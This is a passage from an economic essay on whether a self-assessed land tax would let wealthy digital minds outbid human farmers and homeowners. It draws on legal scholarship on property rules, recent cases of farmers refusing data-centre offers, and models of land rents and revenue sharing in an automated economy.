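 about 0.047 gigawatt-hours of food energy. Solar panels produce about fourteen times as much per hectare, even on the whole-site figure. The gap is larger for maize grown as fuel. A Cornell University study found that it takes about 31 hectares of maize for ethanol to match the energy from one hectare of solar panels (reported in pv magazine, 2025).

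The energy figures don't show which use of the land is worth more, because electricity can't replace food. If solar plants displaced enough farms, food prices would rise and the remaining farmland would earn more. This would help farmers pay the tax but make food harder for everyone to afford.

At present prices, solar power often earns more than food crops on the same land. *Impacts of agrisolar co-location on the food–energy–water nexus and economic security* (Stid, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) examines 925 solar arrays on 3,930 hectares of farmland in California's Central Valley. The arrays reduced food production but made farmers more economically secure. The study calculates a net economic benefit of $124,000 per hectare per year, 25 times the income from using the same land only for food, which implies a food income of about $5,000. Part of the benefit is a return on the panels rather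 than the land, so a bidder's site rent would be lower than $124,000.

Lease payments are a better guide to what an energy company would offer for the land alone. According to ZME Science's account of the Cornell study, leasing land for solar panels could bring farmers three to four times the revenue of growing maize for ethanol.

Even that smaller multiple would be a problem for a farmer under the tax. If the farm is her only income, she can pay to keep out a rival only when the rival's site rent is less than (r + t)/t times her own. With interest at 5%, the limit is 6 times at a 1% tax, 3 times at 2.5% and 1.7 times at 7%, even if she spends nothing on food. A solar company that could earn three or four times as much from the land would be at or beyond her limit at 2.5%, and far beyond it at 7%. So the tax could push farmers off good solar land even if there were no digital minds.

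The farmer could lease the land for panels herself if she knew about the opportunity and was willing to stop farming. If she instead declared what the land was worth as a farm, the solar company could buy it at that price and keep the difference between that price and the land's value for solar.

A digital mind might outbid the solar company too. The company can offer at most what its electricity will sell for, minus its costs, whereas a digital mind could offer part of what it earns by using the electricity. Suppose each digital mind uses 1 kilowatt and earns 1,000 a year more than it needs for computers, upkeep and its share of the panels. A hectare of panels, with enough batteries to get through the night, could run about 110 of them, and together they could offer up to 110,000 a year for the use of the land. Nobody knows the real figures. Whatever they are, digital minds would not pay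 more for a particular hectare than it would cost them to get the same power elsewhere.

### Where the pressure would be weak

If energy from other sources were cheap and plentiful, digital minds would have little reason to bid for farms. Solar power also needs little land to meet a large demand. American farmers use 29.7 million acres to grow maize for ethanol, according to pv magazine, and solar panels could produce the same energy on 3.2% of that area, or less than a million acres. Developers could put panels in deserts instead, and nuclear fusion might one day provide power on very little land.

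How long this abundance would last depends on how fast energy demand grows. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. Demand would then double every five years instead of every 23, and grow a thousandfold in about fifty years instead of more than two centuries. They conclude that sustained growth at the faster rate would use up all of Earth's energy resources within decades, including the fuel for fusion and the sunlight that reaches the planet. Demand could level off long before then, but abundant energy would keep protecting landholders only if it did.

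Digital minds may also not want most land. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects brain emulations to gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while". An owner far from those cities would compete mainly with other humans, and her tax would stay close to the 5,833 of the example. Owners in and around the cities would face the full competition from digital buyers. Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, so "a while" may be short by human standards.

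Better technology can also reduce the amount of land that nobody wants. Bolinger and Bolinger found that as solar plants became cheaper, developers moved into less sunny parts of the United States. The Cornell researchers looked for sites within two miles of existing transmission lines, where a developer would not need to build costly new ones. A remote farm might therefore be safe from buyers only until somebody extended the grid.

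Digital minds might instead be too poor to bid. Hanson expects emulations to multiply so fast that their wages barely cover the cost of existing, while humans are collectively rich. One such emulation could not buy a farm, but many together could make a site very valuable. If a thousand emulations could each spare 100 a year for space, the site rent would be 100,000, the same as in the example. Low wages can even increase what is left over to pay for land.

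Under those conditions, the winning bids would probably come from companies that housed or employed emulations, and many of those companies might have human shareholders. The tax would then move land from the people who lived on it to businesses owned by other people. That would be a milder outcome for humanity as a whole, but farmers would owe just as much tax.

Human wealth would help only if it reached the landholders themselves. If the owner's income and the best rival's site rent both rose tenfold, she would be no worse placed to keep her land than before. Humans could be collectively rich while some owned most of the shares and others owned only a house. A dividend from the tax revenue would raise every owner's income, by an amount that depends on how many digital minds share it.

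## The case for a right to refuse any offer

The owner in the example cannot keep her site under a 7% tax, because the bill depends on what a digital mind could earn there. A third position would leave human landholders with ordinary ownership, which includes the right to refuse any offer. An owner who refuses gives up the money offered, but she doesn't have to pay anyone.

### The example without the tax

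Without the tax, the digital bidder would pay up to 100,000/0.05, or 2 million, for the site. An owner who stays gives up 100,000 a year in interest or rent but keeps the 10,000 the site earns her. She is 90,000 a year poorer than she could be, but she still has her income of 50,000 and owes nothing on the land.

In the earlier formula, she could stay only if tB/(r + t) was no more than H + Y − C. At a tax rate of zero, the left-hand side is zero, so B, the site rent to her rival, no longer affects whether she can stay. She can stay as long as her income covers her living costs. If digital minds learned to earn 1 million a year from the site, their best offer would rise to 20 million, but her budget would stay the same. Under the 7% tax, by contrast, the tax she would owe to keep them out would rise from 58,333 to 583,333 a year.

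This protection covers only the land. Digital minds could still bid up food and electricity until 50,000 was too little to live on, and she might then have to sell. But she could at least hold out for a price that reflected the same boom.

### Consent and compensation

Lawyers describe the choice between these systems in terms from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you own must pay a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your consent if they pay a value set by a court or other public body, even if you would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the sale. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, the same house falls under all three rules. Its owner can refuse a private buyer, must give it up if the government uses eminent domain (compulsory purchase), and cannot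 make a valid sale while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is the holdout problem. They imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a sale could benefit everybody. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the $2 million difference. If 999 of them accepted $8,000, the last could ask for about $2 million, and if enough owners try this, the town gets no park. A public body could solve the problem by setting a price and requiring the owners to sell at it.

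Officials can't tell a bluff from a real attachment. If Taney says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, and his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000, he may be holding out for a higher price or he may love the place.

Under the self-assessed tax, the owner names the price, as under a property rule, but the buyer doesn't need her consent, as under a liability rule. Hanson, in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, calls this an "intermediate form" and says that neither pure rule is always best. He would also use self-assessment to make liability more like property. People would declare in advance how much various injuries would cost them, pay tax on those amounts, and collect them as damages if somebody hurt them.

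Fennell's *Property Attachments* (2019) classifies the tax more firmly, as a liability rule with an unusual way of setting the price. In effect, each owner has to give everyone else a call option on her home, which is a right to buy it at a stated price at any time. Both descriptions could be accurate for human landholders facing digital bidders, because only owners who can afford the tax on a prohibitive price have something close to a right to refuse.

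Calabresi and Melamed also point out that the efficient outcome can depend on who holds the right at the start, because what people will pay depends on their wealth. Suppose the owner in the example would turn down even 2 million. If she has the right to refuse, no sale could leave both sides better off, so it is efficient for her to keep the site. If she has to pay to keep it, she can offer no more than her income allows, and by the same test it is efficient for the bidder to have it. Anyone who calls her refusal wasteful is therefore assuming that she ought to match the bid. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related complaint in *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (Marginal Revolution, 2017), that the tax forces people to live by what they could pay instead of what they would accept.

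Legal scholars still disagree about whether liability rules are better than property rules. According to *Optional Law in Property*, some have developed new kinds of liability rule that they consider superior. Several property scholars reply that the examples behind this work are not really about property, and that the owner's consent should be the default for property.

### Farmers who turned down data centres

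Companies looking for data-centre sites have recently offered American farmers prices as far above ordinary values as the bid in the example. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, describes the case of Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare. In 2025, an unnamed AI company approached dozens of landowners in Mason County, Kentucky, where farmland sells for about $6,000 an acre. It offered Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres, and Bare $48,000 an acre for 463. Bare briefly signed a contract, partly because she feared that the company would invoke eminent domain, but both women then refused. (Farm Policy News (2026) quotes a Guardian report with different figures, more than $33 million for 650 acres.)

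Tim Grosser, another Kentucky farmer, turned down $10 million for 250 acres in November 2025, five times what he had paid 30 years earlier. According to Farm Policy News, he would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to learn more about the project. In Pennsylvania, developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, or $15.7 million. Ma (2026), in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*, reports that he instead sold the development rights to a farmland trust for just under $2 million, so the land can only be used for farming.

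A forced-sale rule would have changed the Kentucky case a great deal. At 5% interest, a price of $6,000 an acre implies an annual site rent of about $300 an acre, or $160,000 for the 534 acres the company wanted. The table assumes the company's offers were the most it would pay.

| Yearly tax | Price of the 534 acres as farmland | Price that keeps the company out | Tax on that price |
|---|---|---|---|
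| 1% | $2.7 million | $22.1 million | $221,000 |
| 2.5% | $2.1 million | $17.7 million | $441,000 |
| 7% | $1.3 million | $11.0 million | $772,000 |

At every rate, the tax would be more than the land earns as farmland. All of the family's land, about 1,200 acres, would earn roughly $360,000 on the same assumption, enough to cover the tax at 1% but not at 2.5%.

The family might also have received far less money. If they had declared the ordinary farm price before they heard about the data centre, the company could have taken both farms for $1.3 million under a 7% tax, without asking them. Under ordinary ownership, it had to offer more than $26 million, and the family could still refuse.

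Raudabaugh's deal would have protected him even under the tax, as long as he made it before a developer bought the farm. Once the trust held the development rights, he would only have had to outbid other farmers.

These cases show that some owners will refuse ten times the ordinary price, but not how many do. Refusals are more newsworthy than sales, and the company in Mason County did assemble more than 2,000 acres from owners willing to sell. The local planning commission has approved the rezoning. The data centre, if built, would stand beside the Huddleston farm.

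A right to refuse also does not help people who still need to buy land. Ambrook, a publication for farmers, warns that land becomes unaffordable for these buyers when data centres will pay four or five times an already inflated price.

### Legal and libertarian objections to the tax

*In Defense of the Fee Simple* (Wyman, 2017) is the fullest legal defence of ordinary land ownership. The fee simple is the legal name for ownership of land with no end date, and it covers over 99% of private land in the United States. Wyman says that critics of the fee simple have yet to show that much land is in the wrong hands, that this form of ownership is the cause, or that replacing it would do more good than harm. Zoning and other planning rules, for instance, might instead be keeping land from better uses.

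Wyman would object to the tax even if it improved the use of land. She draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will. Under the tax, anyone with enough money could make an owner leave for any reason. Paying the owner doesn't remove this power, because the buyer still decides whether and when she leaves. The owner would find it harder to plan where to work or send her children to school, and she might come to feel inferior to those who could displace her.

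A supporter of forced sale could reply that owners who hold out already have a similar power over developers. Wyman answers that forced sale would give power to different people. Many people own a home and can refuse to sell it, but far fewer have the capital and know-how to assemble land. She is writing about inequality between humans. If digital minds had most of the capital and acted much faster than humans, the group able to displace others might include hardly any humans.

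Fennell's objections are more practical. She imagines a parent, Alice, whose house would be worth several times more to her if she could stay until her five-year-old finishes school. Alice can declare a price that reflects all those years and pay tax on it, but someone could still buy the house halfway through. Even a tenant with a lease has more security. Posner and Weyl suggested letting owners reserve their property for a year or two, after giving buyers a last chance to take it, but Alice needs more than a decade.

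The second problem Fennell raises is that the value of a home depends on the neighbours. In her example, a man's house is worth $400,000 to him while his friends live on the same street, but only $100,000 if a developer buys all the other houses. He can lower his declared price afterwards, but nobody compensates him for the $300,000 he has lost. Developers can already buy out a street one house at a time, but neighbours would find this much harder to resist if none of them could refuse to sell.

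Fennell still thinks holdouts are a serious and growing problem in cities and that owners' vetoes do more harm than they used to, and she doesn't defend an absolute right to refuse. One of her suggestions is to let the man who is left behind force the developer to buy his house too.

Epstein argues in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* that a good system must restrain both the owner and the person who forces the sale, which is far harder than restraining either one alone. Under Posner and Weyl's rules, the main restraint on a buyer is the tax it must pay on its own declared price. That tax might not deter a digital mind with a large fortune from buying land it barely uses.

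Libertarian critics object to the loss of consent itself. In the Cato Institute's review of *Radical Markets*, the economist David Henderson calls the property proposal "horrific" because it makes ownership conditional. Henderson calculates that a 7% tax on his own $900,000 house would cost $63,000 a year, but he leaves out the fall in house prices that the tax would cause. With interest at 5%, his house would be worth about $375,000, less than half its current value, and the yearly tax would be about $26,000.

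D'Amato, in a review for Libertarianism.org, argues that a free market needs the right not to trade as much as the right to trade. He thinks it is good that a few holdouts can stop a huge development in a free society, because such projects should have broad consensus. He also writes favourably of the nineteenth-century anarchist Benjamin Tucker, who wanted to limit land ownership to people who occupy and use their land. Such a limit would protect a human farmer against digital bidders, but not a human investor who kept the land empty.

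### What a refusal costs other people

Supporters of the tax answer that an owner's freedom to refuse limits everyone else's. In *Why Markets?*, a review of *Radical Markets*, Dagan (2019) argues that markets should serve people's autonomy as well as their welfare, and he worries about applying the tax to people's main homes. Hitzig and Weyl (2019) reply in *A Crossroads, Not an Island* that a homeowner's freedom would fall only "by a bit", since she could still pay a premium for complete security, while every other citizen would gain a chance to buy the home and a share of the revenue. They concede that homes should not be the first property taxed this way.

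How much freedom the owner loses depends on the premium. In the example, the premium is 58,333 a year, more than her whole income. Her human neighbours would gain a chance to buy the site, but few could afford to, because they would also have to outbid digital minds.

Hitzig and Weyl also compare the tax to a reform of feudalism. They argue that letting landless serfs buy pieces of their lords' estates would surely increase freedom overall. Something similar happened on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Wyman recounts that the British had handed out most of the land there by lottery, and that tenants later campaigned to own their farms outright. The tenants complained that insecure leases let landlords pressure them over how they voted. In 1875, the island's government forced the remaining landlords to sell, taking away their right to refuse so that tenants could become owners with that right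 themselves.

The comparison would favour the tax if a few humans held most of the land and many poor digital minds had none. In this scenario, though, the bidders are richer than the owners, so the tax would be more like a rule that let lords buy out smallholders.

A refusal may also do less harm to others than supporters of forced sale suppose. If competition has pushed bids for the example site up to 2 million, the winning bidder would only break even, so it loses nothing when the owner refuses. She bears the 90,000 a year of lost income herself. This weakens Hanson's earlier comparison with pollution, which mostly harms other people. Others do lose if the bidder would have kept part of the gain, if its customers would have benefited, or if a larger project needs her plot. Liability rules are meant to solve the last of these problems, and ordinary law already has one for it.

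### Eminent domain and property taxes

Ordinary owners do not have a complete right to refuse, because the government can take property through eminent domain. The US Supreme Court requires the government to pay fair market value, which is roughly what the property would sell for. The legal scholar Yun-chien Chang presents evidence that authorities in the United States and Taiwan tend to pay less than that, according to a review on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Chang would add bonuses for people who have lived in their homes for a long time. The reviewer thinks the difficulty of setting fair compensation is a reason to use eminent domain less often.

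In the example, the government might pay more than a buyer would under the self-assessed tax. With digital minds in the market and no tax, the site's fair market value would be close to 2 million. Under a 7% tax, the owner could afford to declare at most about 714,000.

Under eminent domain, governments take land for public uses, whereas the tax would let any private buyer take it for any purpose. Wyman describes the tax as privatising eminent domain, though she notes that American law already lets some private companies, such as utilities, use that power. So even with a right to refuse private offers, human owners could lose their land if governments used eminent domain to supply digital minds with electricity.

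Ordinary property taxes are a more routine threat. Officials base them on the estimated market value of land and buildings, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy. Digital bidders would raise that value. A 1% property tax on the example site would cost 16,667 a year, the same as a 1% self-assessed tax. At a 7% rate, the owner would owe 58,333 a year and could lose the site if she didn't pay, even if she had the right to refuse offers.

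Refusing an offer therefore costs little only if the tax rate is low or officials value the land for its present use. A 1% tax based on what she earns from the site herself would come to about 1,700 a year. Voters can also demand relief. More than a dozen American states have passed major property tax reforms since 2023, according to the Lincoln Institute, and campaigners have proposed further exemptions and constitutional limits. Human landholders could win similar protection from digital bidders if they had enough votes.

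## Whether being paid the declared price makes good the loss

Being paid the declared price may not make good a seller's loss, although supporters of the tax can answer the demand for a right to refuse by pointing out that she named the price herself. If she asked for 833,333 and a digital mind paid it, she could still be worse off, because the tax lowers what any buyer will pay, her income limits what she can ask, and some of what she gives up may have no price.

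### The fall in sale prices

With r as the interest rate and t as the tax rate, capitalisation lowers the price of a site with rent R from R/r to R/(r + t). The share of the price that it removes is

t/(r + t)

With interest at 5% and the tax at 7%, that share is 58%, and the most a digital bidder would pay for the example site drops from 2,000,000 to 833,333. An owner who sold for 2,000,000 and invested the money at 5% would receive 100,000 a year, which equals the site rent, so she could rent her old site back. If she sold for 833,333, she would receive only 41,667 a year. Even with her other income of 40,000, she would be more than 18,000 a year short of the rent.

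The table gives the fall in price for other tax and interest rates, assuming that site rents stay constant.

| Interest rate | 2.5% tax | 5% tax | 7% tax | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45% | 63% | 70% | 77% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

Posner and Weyl's estimate that taxes of 5 to 10% would cut prices by 50 to 75% fits the formula if interest rates are between about 3.3% and 5%. Sellers would lose less if interest rates were high. At 20%, they could earn about 74,000 a year on the proceeds. Rent growth increases the loss. If bidders expect rents to grow by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, a 7% tax cuts the price by 70%.

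Whoever owns the property when the government announces the tax bears this whole loss. Somebody who later buys the site for 833,333 and sells it for the same price loses nothing. Posner and Weyl accept that the wealthy would be unhappy, along with many elderly people who live off their capital, and that others might think it unfair to people who worked hard to buy a house.

They reply that people who sell for less also buy for less, which is a fair answer for someone who swaps one house for another. But cheaper property is little help to a retired farmer who meant to live on the proceeds, since food and medicine won't have become 58% cheaper.

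Posner and Weyl also say that the public can choose to compensate the losers, and the first use they list for the revenue is "compensating the owners thus expropriated". The owner of the example site has lost 1,166,667, which is also the present value of collecting 58,333 a year from the site forever. Compensating her in full would therefore leave no revenue from the site for anyone else.

Their remaining suggestion is to phase the tax in. If the government announced a 7% tax but waited ten years before collecting it, the price would fall by 36% straight away because buyers would anticipate the tax, but without the delay it would fall by 58%. Posner and Weyl would start with newly created public licences, which, unlike farms and houses, have no existing owners to lose anything.

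Owners could also suffer the loss more than once. Raising the tax from 2.5% to 7% would cut the price of the example site from 1.33 million to 833,333. Posner and Weyl think a tax with a clear efficiency purpose is unlikely to keep rising unless owners can deduct their improvements, but an owner of bare land has no improvements to deduct.

How much the seller has lost also depends on the baseline. Before digital minds arrived, the site was worth 200,000, so 833,333 is about four times what she had then. A follower of Henry George would say that she, like the drunk man in Sun Yat-sen's story, did nothing to earn the increase, and that the 1,166,667 she didn't receive was never rightly hers.

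That reasoning is less persuasive when the owner declares only what the site is worth to her. She then receives 83,333, which yields 4,167 a year, whereas the land gave her 10,000 a year before the tax. The tax caused this loss before the sale. It took 5,833 a year, leaving her 4,167 from the site, and the sale keeps her income at that level. A supporter can therefore truthfully say that the buyer has paid her in full, but only for a property whose value the tax had already reduced.

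### Property that money does not replace

These calculations treat land as a source of income. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguished property that people hold for its money value from property that has become part of who they are. Her best-known example is a wedding ring. Insurance money makes good the loss when the ring is stolen from a jeweller, but not when it is stolen from someone who has worn it through a marriage. Radin's test is whether a replacement would relieve the pain of losing the object.

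She thought a home could pass this test, and a legal system built on her view might protect family homes with a property rule even against the government. She did not want to protect every attachment, because some are unhealthy. Her argument would also help only some human landholders. If a digital mind offered the same price for two neighboring sites, a woman who had lived on one for forty years would have a strong claim to keep it, while an investor who had never visited the other would have hardly any.

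The psychologist Marc Fried studied a loss of this kind in Boston's West End, a working-class district that the city cleared in the late 1950s. His *Grieving for a Lost Home* (1963) draws on interviews with residents before they moved and about two years afterwards. He found signs of fairly severe or lasting grief in 46% of the women and 38% of the men. Such grief was more common among people who had liked the district most.

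Most West Enders were tenants, and none of them had named a price for leaving, so Fried's figures can't show whether being paid a price they had chosen would have consoled them. The city also cleared the whole district, so he couldn't compare them with neighbours who stayed. But the study does suggest that people can grieve for a place without owning any of it. The West Enders missed the streets and the people as well as their flats. A farmer who sold to a digital mind might move down the road and keep her friends. But if digital minds bought the whole valley, she would lose her friends too, and she may not have thought to include that loss in her price.

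Posner and Weyl expect people to form fewer attachments to their property under the tax, just as people who get around by Uber or Zipcar have less chance to fall in love with a car. "People can be train enthusiasts without owning trains," they write. They also cite Weyl and Zhang's result that it is efficient for the tax to discourage owners from investing in things that only they value. An attachment is useless to the next owner, so it is wasted whenever the property changes hands.

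This may turn out to be true of people who grow up under the tax, but it doesn't help people who already love a place when the digital bidders arrive. The Kentucky farmers who refused ten times the ordinary price suggest that such people exist. In this argument, never becoming attached to a home also counts as a benefit. On Radin's view, people who gave up such ties would lose something that matters, even if they never had to grieve.

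Posner and Weyl make some allowance for attachment by recommending a lower tax on property whose value to its owner "consistently grows with time possessed", a description that fits many family homes. But they would put keepsakes and heirlooms in one category and all real estate in another, so a family farm would not get the low rate given to heirlooms.

They also argue that the tax would give more people a secure home. Nearly 40% of American families rent, often because they can't raise the money to buy, and under the tax a house would cost only a quarter to a half of its current price. That is a fair point where humans bid only against each other. But on land that digital minds want, a tenant who can't raise 2,000,000 probably can't raise 833,333 either, or pay the tax of 58,333 a year afterwards.

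### Why an owner cannot simply ask for more

An owner who is strongly attached to her property would want to add the value of that attachment to the declared price, but the yearly tax bill limits how much she can add. The highest price she can sustain is her income after living costs, divided by the tax rate.

Suppose a landholder needs 20,000 a year to live on, which leaves her 30,000 for the tax, and she would not willingly leave for less than 3 million. At a 7% tax, declaring 3 million would cost her 210,000 a year, and the most she can afford to declare is 428,571. A digital mind could then buy her land at that declared price, which is only a seventh of the least she would have willingly accepted.

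A second owner with the same attachment and living costs, but a total income of 250,000, could declare 3 million and stay. Her declared price would be seven times the first owner's, though both women would turn down the same offers in an ordinary market. The declared price therefore measures attachment only among owners who can afford the tax on a price that reflects it. A lower tax rate would let more owners declare such a price. At 1%, the poorer owner could just afford to declare 3 million.

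She might try borrowing. To keep out a bidder who values the site at 833,333, she has to pay 58,333 a year, but she has only 30,000 left after living costs. If she borrowed the other 28,333 every year at 5% interest, with the site as security, her debt would reach the site's full value after about eighteen and a half years. This could work well for an owner of 80 who wants to die at home and doesn't mind leaving her children nothing, but an owner of 40 would lose the site before she turned 60.

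Posner and Weyl observe that tenants already face the risk of rising prices without insurance, and that such rises rarely drive them out. But those tenants compete with other humans, few of whom can pay ten times as much for the same home.

### Whether the proceeds would keep their value

A seller who invested well might still end up richer than a neighbour who kept her land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagine an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work, so nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. They expect interest rates in such an economy to be many times higher than 5%. Restrepo (2025), a chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes a similar economy, in which growth comes from adding computing power and workers' share of income falls towards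 zero. If the example owner's 40,000 came from a job, she might come to depend on her investments.

Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would be a poor investment in that economy. It doesn't help produce robots, computers or energy, and much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, which they expect to matter less. Billionaires might bid for the world's most beautiful beach, but not for single-family homes around Kansas City. That would hurt the poorer half of Americans, who hold about half of their wealth in real estate.

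On that reasoning, a forced sale could rescue a homeowner from a bad investment. But digital minds would have little reason to buy her house, because they would want land that was becoming more useful to them. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, which might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. Under the tax, digital minds would then buy people out of the land most likely to keep pace with the economy and leave them with the rest.

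If everyone expects rents to rise, the sale price should already reflect the increase. A seller who receives that full price, and earns the same return on it as other investors, is no poorer on average for having sold. She ends up poorer if she had to declare less than the full price, if rents grow faster than bidders expected, or if her investments do worse than other people's.

The next table shows how many such sites she could buy after twenty years if she starts with the full price of one and spends 4% of her savings each year.

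| Return on her savings | Site price grows 2% a year | Site price grows 6% a year | Site price grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 13.1 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

A landholder who is bought out and invests the payment can later buy a comparable site only if her return, minus what she spends, at least matches the growth in site prices. Even then, she would need enough income to pay the tax on whatever she bought.

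#### What ordinary savers would earn

Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to earn higher returns than poor ones, as the largest American university endowments did compared with smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can pay for better advice and can buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. 42% of Americans own no shares.

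In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell was fairly relaxed about this. He pointed out that ordinary investors can still invest in most of the value of American companies, and he expected AI to make it cheaper for firms to go public. He also argued that if machines became productive enough to replace most workers, returns would probably be so high that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people".

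The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, thought it would depend on who captures the gains. The gains from electricity went mostly to the businesses that used it, so a broad share index would have done well, whereas the profits from social media went to a few platforms. He also thought that returns could fall if people stopped wanting much more of what machines produce.

Trammell gave the example of a robot that can build a hundred robots in a year. The interest rate measured in robots is then about 10,000%, but the price of robots may be collapsing at the same time. Someone who has sold land could find that their savings buy a hundred times as many robots as before but less land, because nobody can manufacture more land.

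#### How fast land rents would grow

Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, and say it shows few signs of rising. Including urban land would make the share much higher. If the share stays at 5% while the economy grows by 20% a year, resource rents also grow by 20% a year. A seller would then have to save enough of her return for her wealth to grow as fast as the economy.

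Trammell and Patel expect resource rents' share of the economy to approach 100% eventually, once solar panels and robot factories cover the world. A rise from 5% would multiply rents by about twenty, on top of the growth of the economy. That would add about 3% a year to the growth of rents if it took a century, or about 6% if it took fifty years. The seller could protect herself by buying shares in companies that own land and energy sites, which would give her part of the rising rent but not a place to live.

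Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that cheap automated goods need not push land rents up at all. The model has an automated good, something in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good. When everybody puts the same relative weight on land and the general resource, total land rent is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

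Here p is the rent per unit of land, S is the amount of land, and M is the total stock of the general resource. The automated good uses qX of that stock, where q is the amount needed per unit and X is the number of units. The ratio β/γ is how much people care about land compared with consuming the general resource. Better automation lowers q, but people respond by buying more units, and rent rises only if qX falls.

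Land rents therefore depend on how quickly people get tired of what machines make. If they soon have enough, they spend what they save on competing for land. If they keep wanting more, they spend the money on automated goods and land rents fall. In Song's simulations, the price of the scarce good rises by 7.1 in the first case and falls by 3.7 in the second, in an economy with resources of 10 per person. Demand for AI chips looks more like the second case. Patel mentioned in the interview that the H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though better chips are now available.

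In the basic version of Song's model, automated goods are produced without land, whereas digital minds would want land to run on. An extension about computing hardware is closer to their situation. When hardware is one input among several, better technology gets more out of it and its rent falls almost to zero. When hardware sets a hard limit on output, its rent persists, rising by about a third in the simulation. This suggests that someone who sold an energy site would have little to regret if engineers kept getting more computing out of each hectare, but a lot to regret if suitable sites became the limit on how many digital minds could exist.

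#### Whether humans would remain the owners

All of this assumes that sellers hold on to their investments. Money is easier to spend by accident than land the owner can't bear to part with. Trammell and Patel warn that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could almost never earn it back. Ownership could also be lost more slowly. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) finds that when a country pays AI rents to foreigners, ownership of capital gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on residents can't reach it.

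In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay questions the assumption, crucial for sellers, that humans would still own the capital. The commenter expects AIs to own nearly all of it because they would understand new kinds of investment sooner than people do.

The comment draws on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which compares humans with the landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Before then, capital had mostly meant land. Once it came to include factories and machines, the aristocrats lost relative power even though they were rich when the change began. Their history suggests that keeping land can be risky, as can selling it and buying the wrong shares.

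A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that a peaceful fall in the human share of wealth need not be bad, just as it is not bad for children to inherit the world from their parents. Somebody with a smaller share of a much larger economy could live very well. But land goes to the highest bidder, so a seller who doubled her money while other bidders became ten times richer would be less able to buy a site than when she sold.

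## Who receives the revenue when digital minds can be copied

A former owner might receive a share of the tax revenue as well as the sale price. A digital mind that buys the example site and declares a value of 833,333 pays 58,333 a year in tax, and the government could pass some of that on to the former owner. A large enough share would let her keep the value of the land despite losing the land itself, but she would lose much of that value too if most of the revenue went to digital minds.

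Posner and Weyl expect the tax to raise 10 to 20% of national income in most developed countries. Each use they suggest for the revenue, from tax cuts to a basic income, would affect humans and digital minds differently. Lower taxes on capital would mostly benefit whoever owned it. Public spending would favor humans if it went to hospitals and digital minds if it went to power lines.

One argument for sharing the revenue with neighbours, workers and voters draws on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, which suggests paying people in proportion to how strongly their effort affects the value of capital. If digital minds did nearly all the work, this principle would give them nearly all the revenue.

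### What a share of the tax is worth to a seller

Suppose the government pays out all the revenue as an equal dividend. Posner and Weyl do not discuss digital claimants, so the sums that follow are an inference from their rules. As before, R is the bidder's site rent, r the interest rate and t the tax rate. The owner sells for the most the bidder would pay, R/(r + t), and invests the money, which earns her rR/(r + t) a year. The new owner pays tR/(r + t) in tax. If the seller's dividend is a fraction s of the tax on one site, her yearly income from the sale and the dividend together is

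R(r + st)/(r + t)

When s is 1, the r + t cancels out and she receives R, whatever the tax rate. In the example, R is 100,000 a year, exactly enough to rent the site back. The dividend then fully offsets the reduction in the sale price caused by capitalisation.

This requires one taxed site for every claimant. The table starts with a society in which each human owns one taxed site, then adds digital minds that share equally in the revenue but do not increase the number of sites.

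| Digital minds per human | s | Yearly dividend | Seller's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or humans alone share | 1 | 58,333 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 29,167 | 70,833 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5,833 | 47,500 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 583 | 42,250 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 58 | 41,725 |

With nine digital minds per human, she is 52,500 short of the rent. Her other income of 40,000 would not cover the gap, and she no longer earns the 10,000 that the site brought her before she sold it. Digital minds as a group would receive 90% of all the tax, including any paid by the remaining human landholders.

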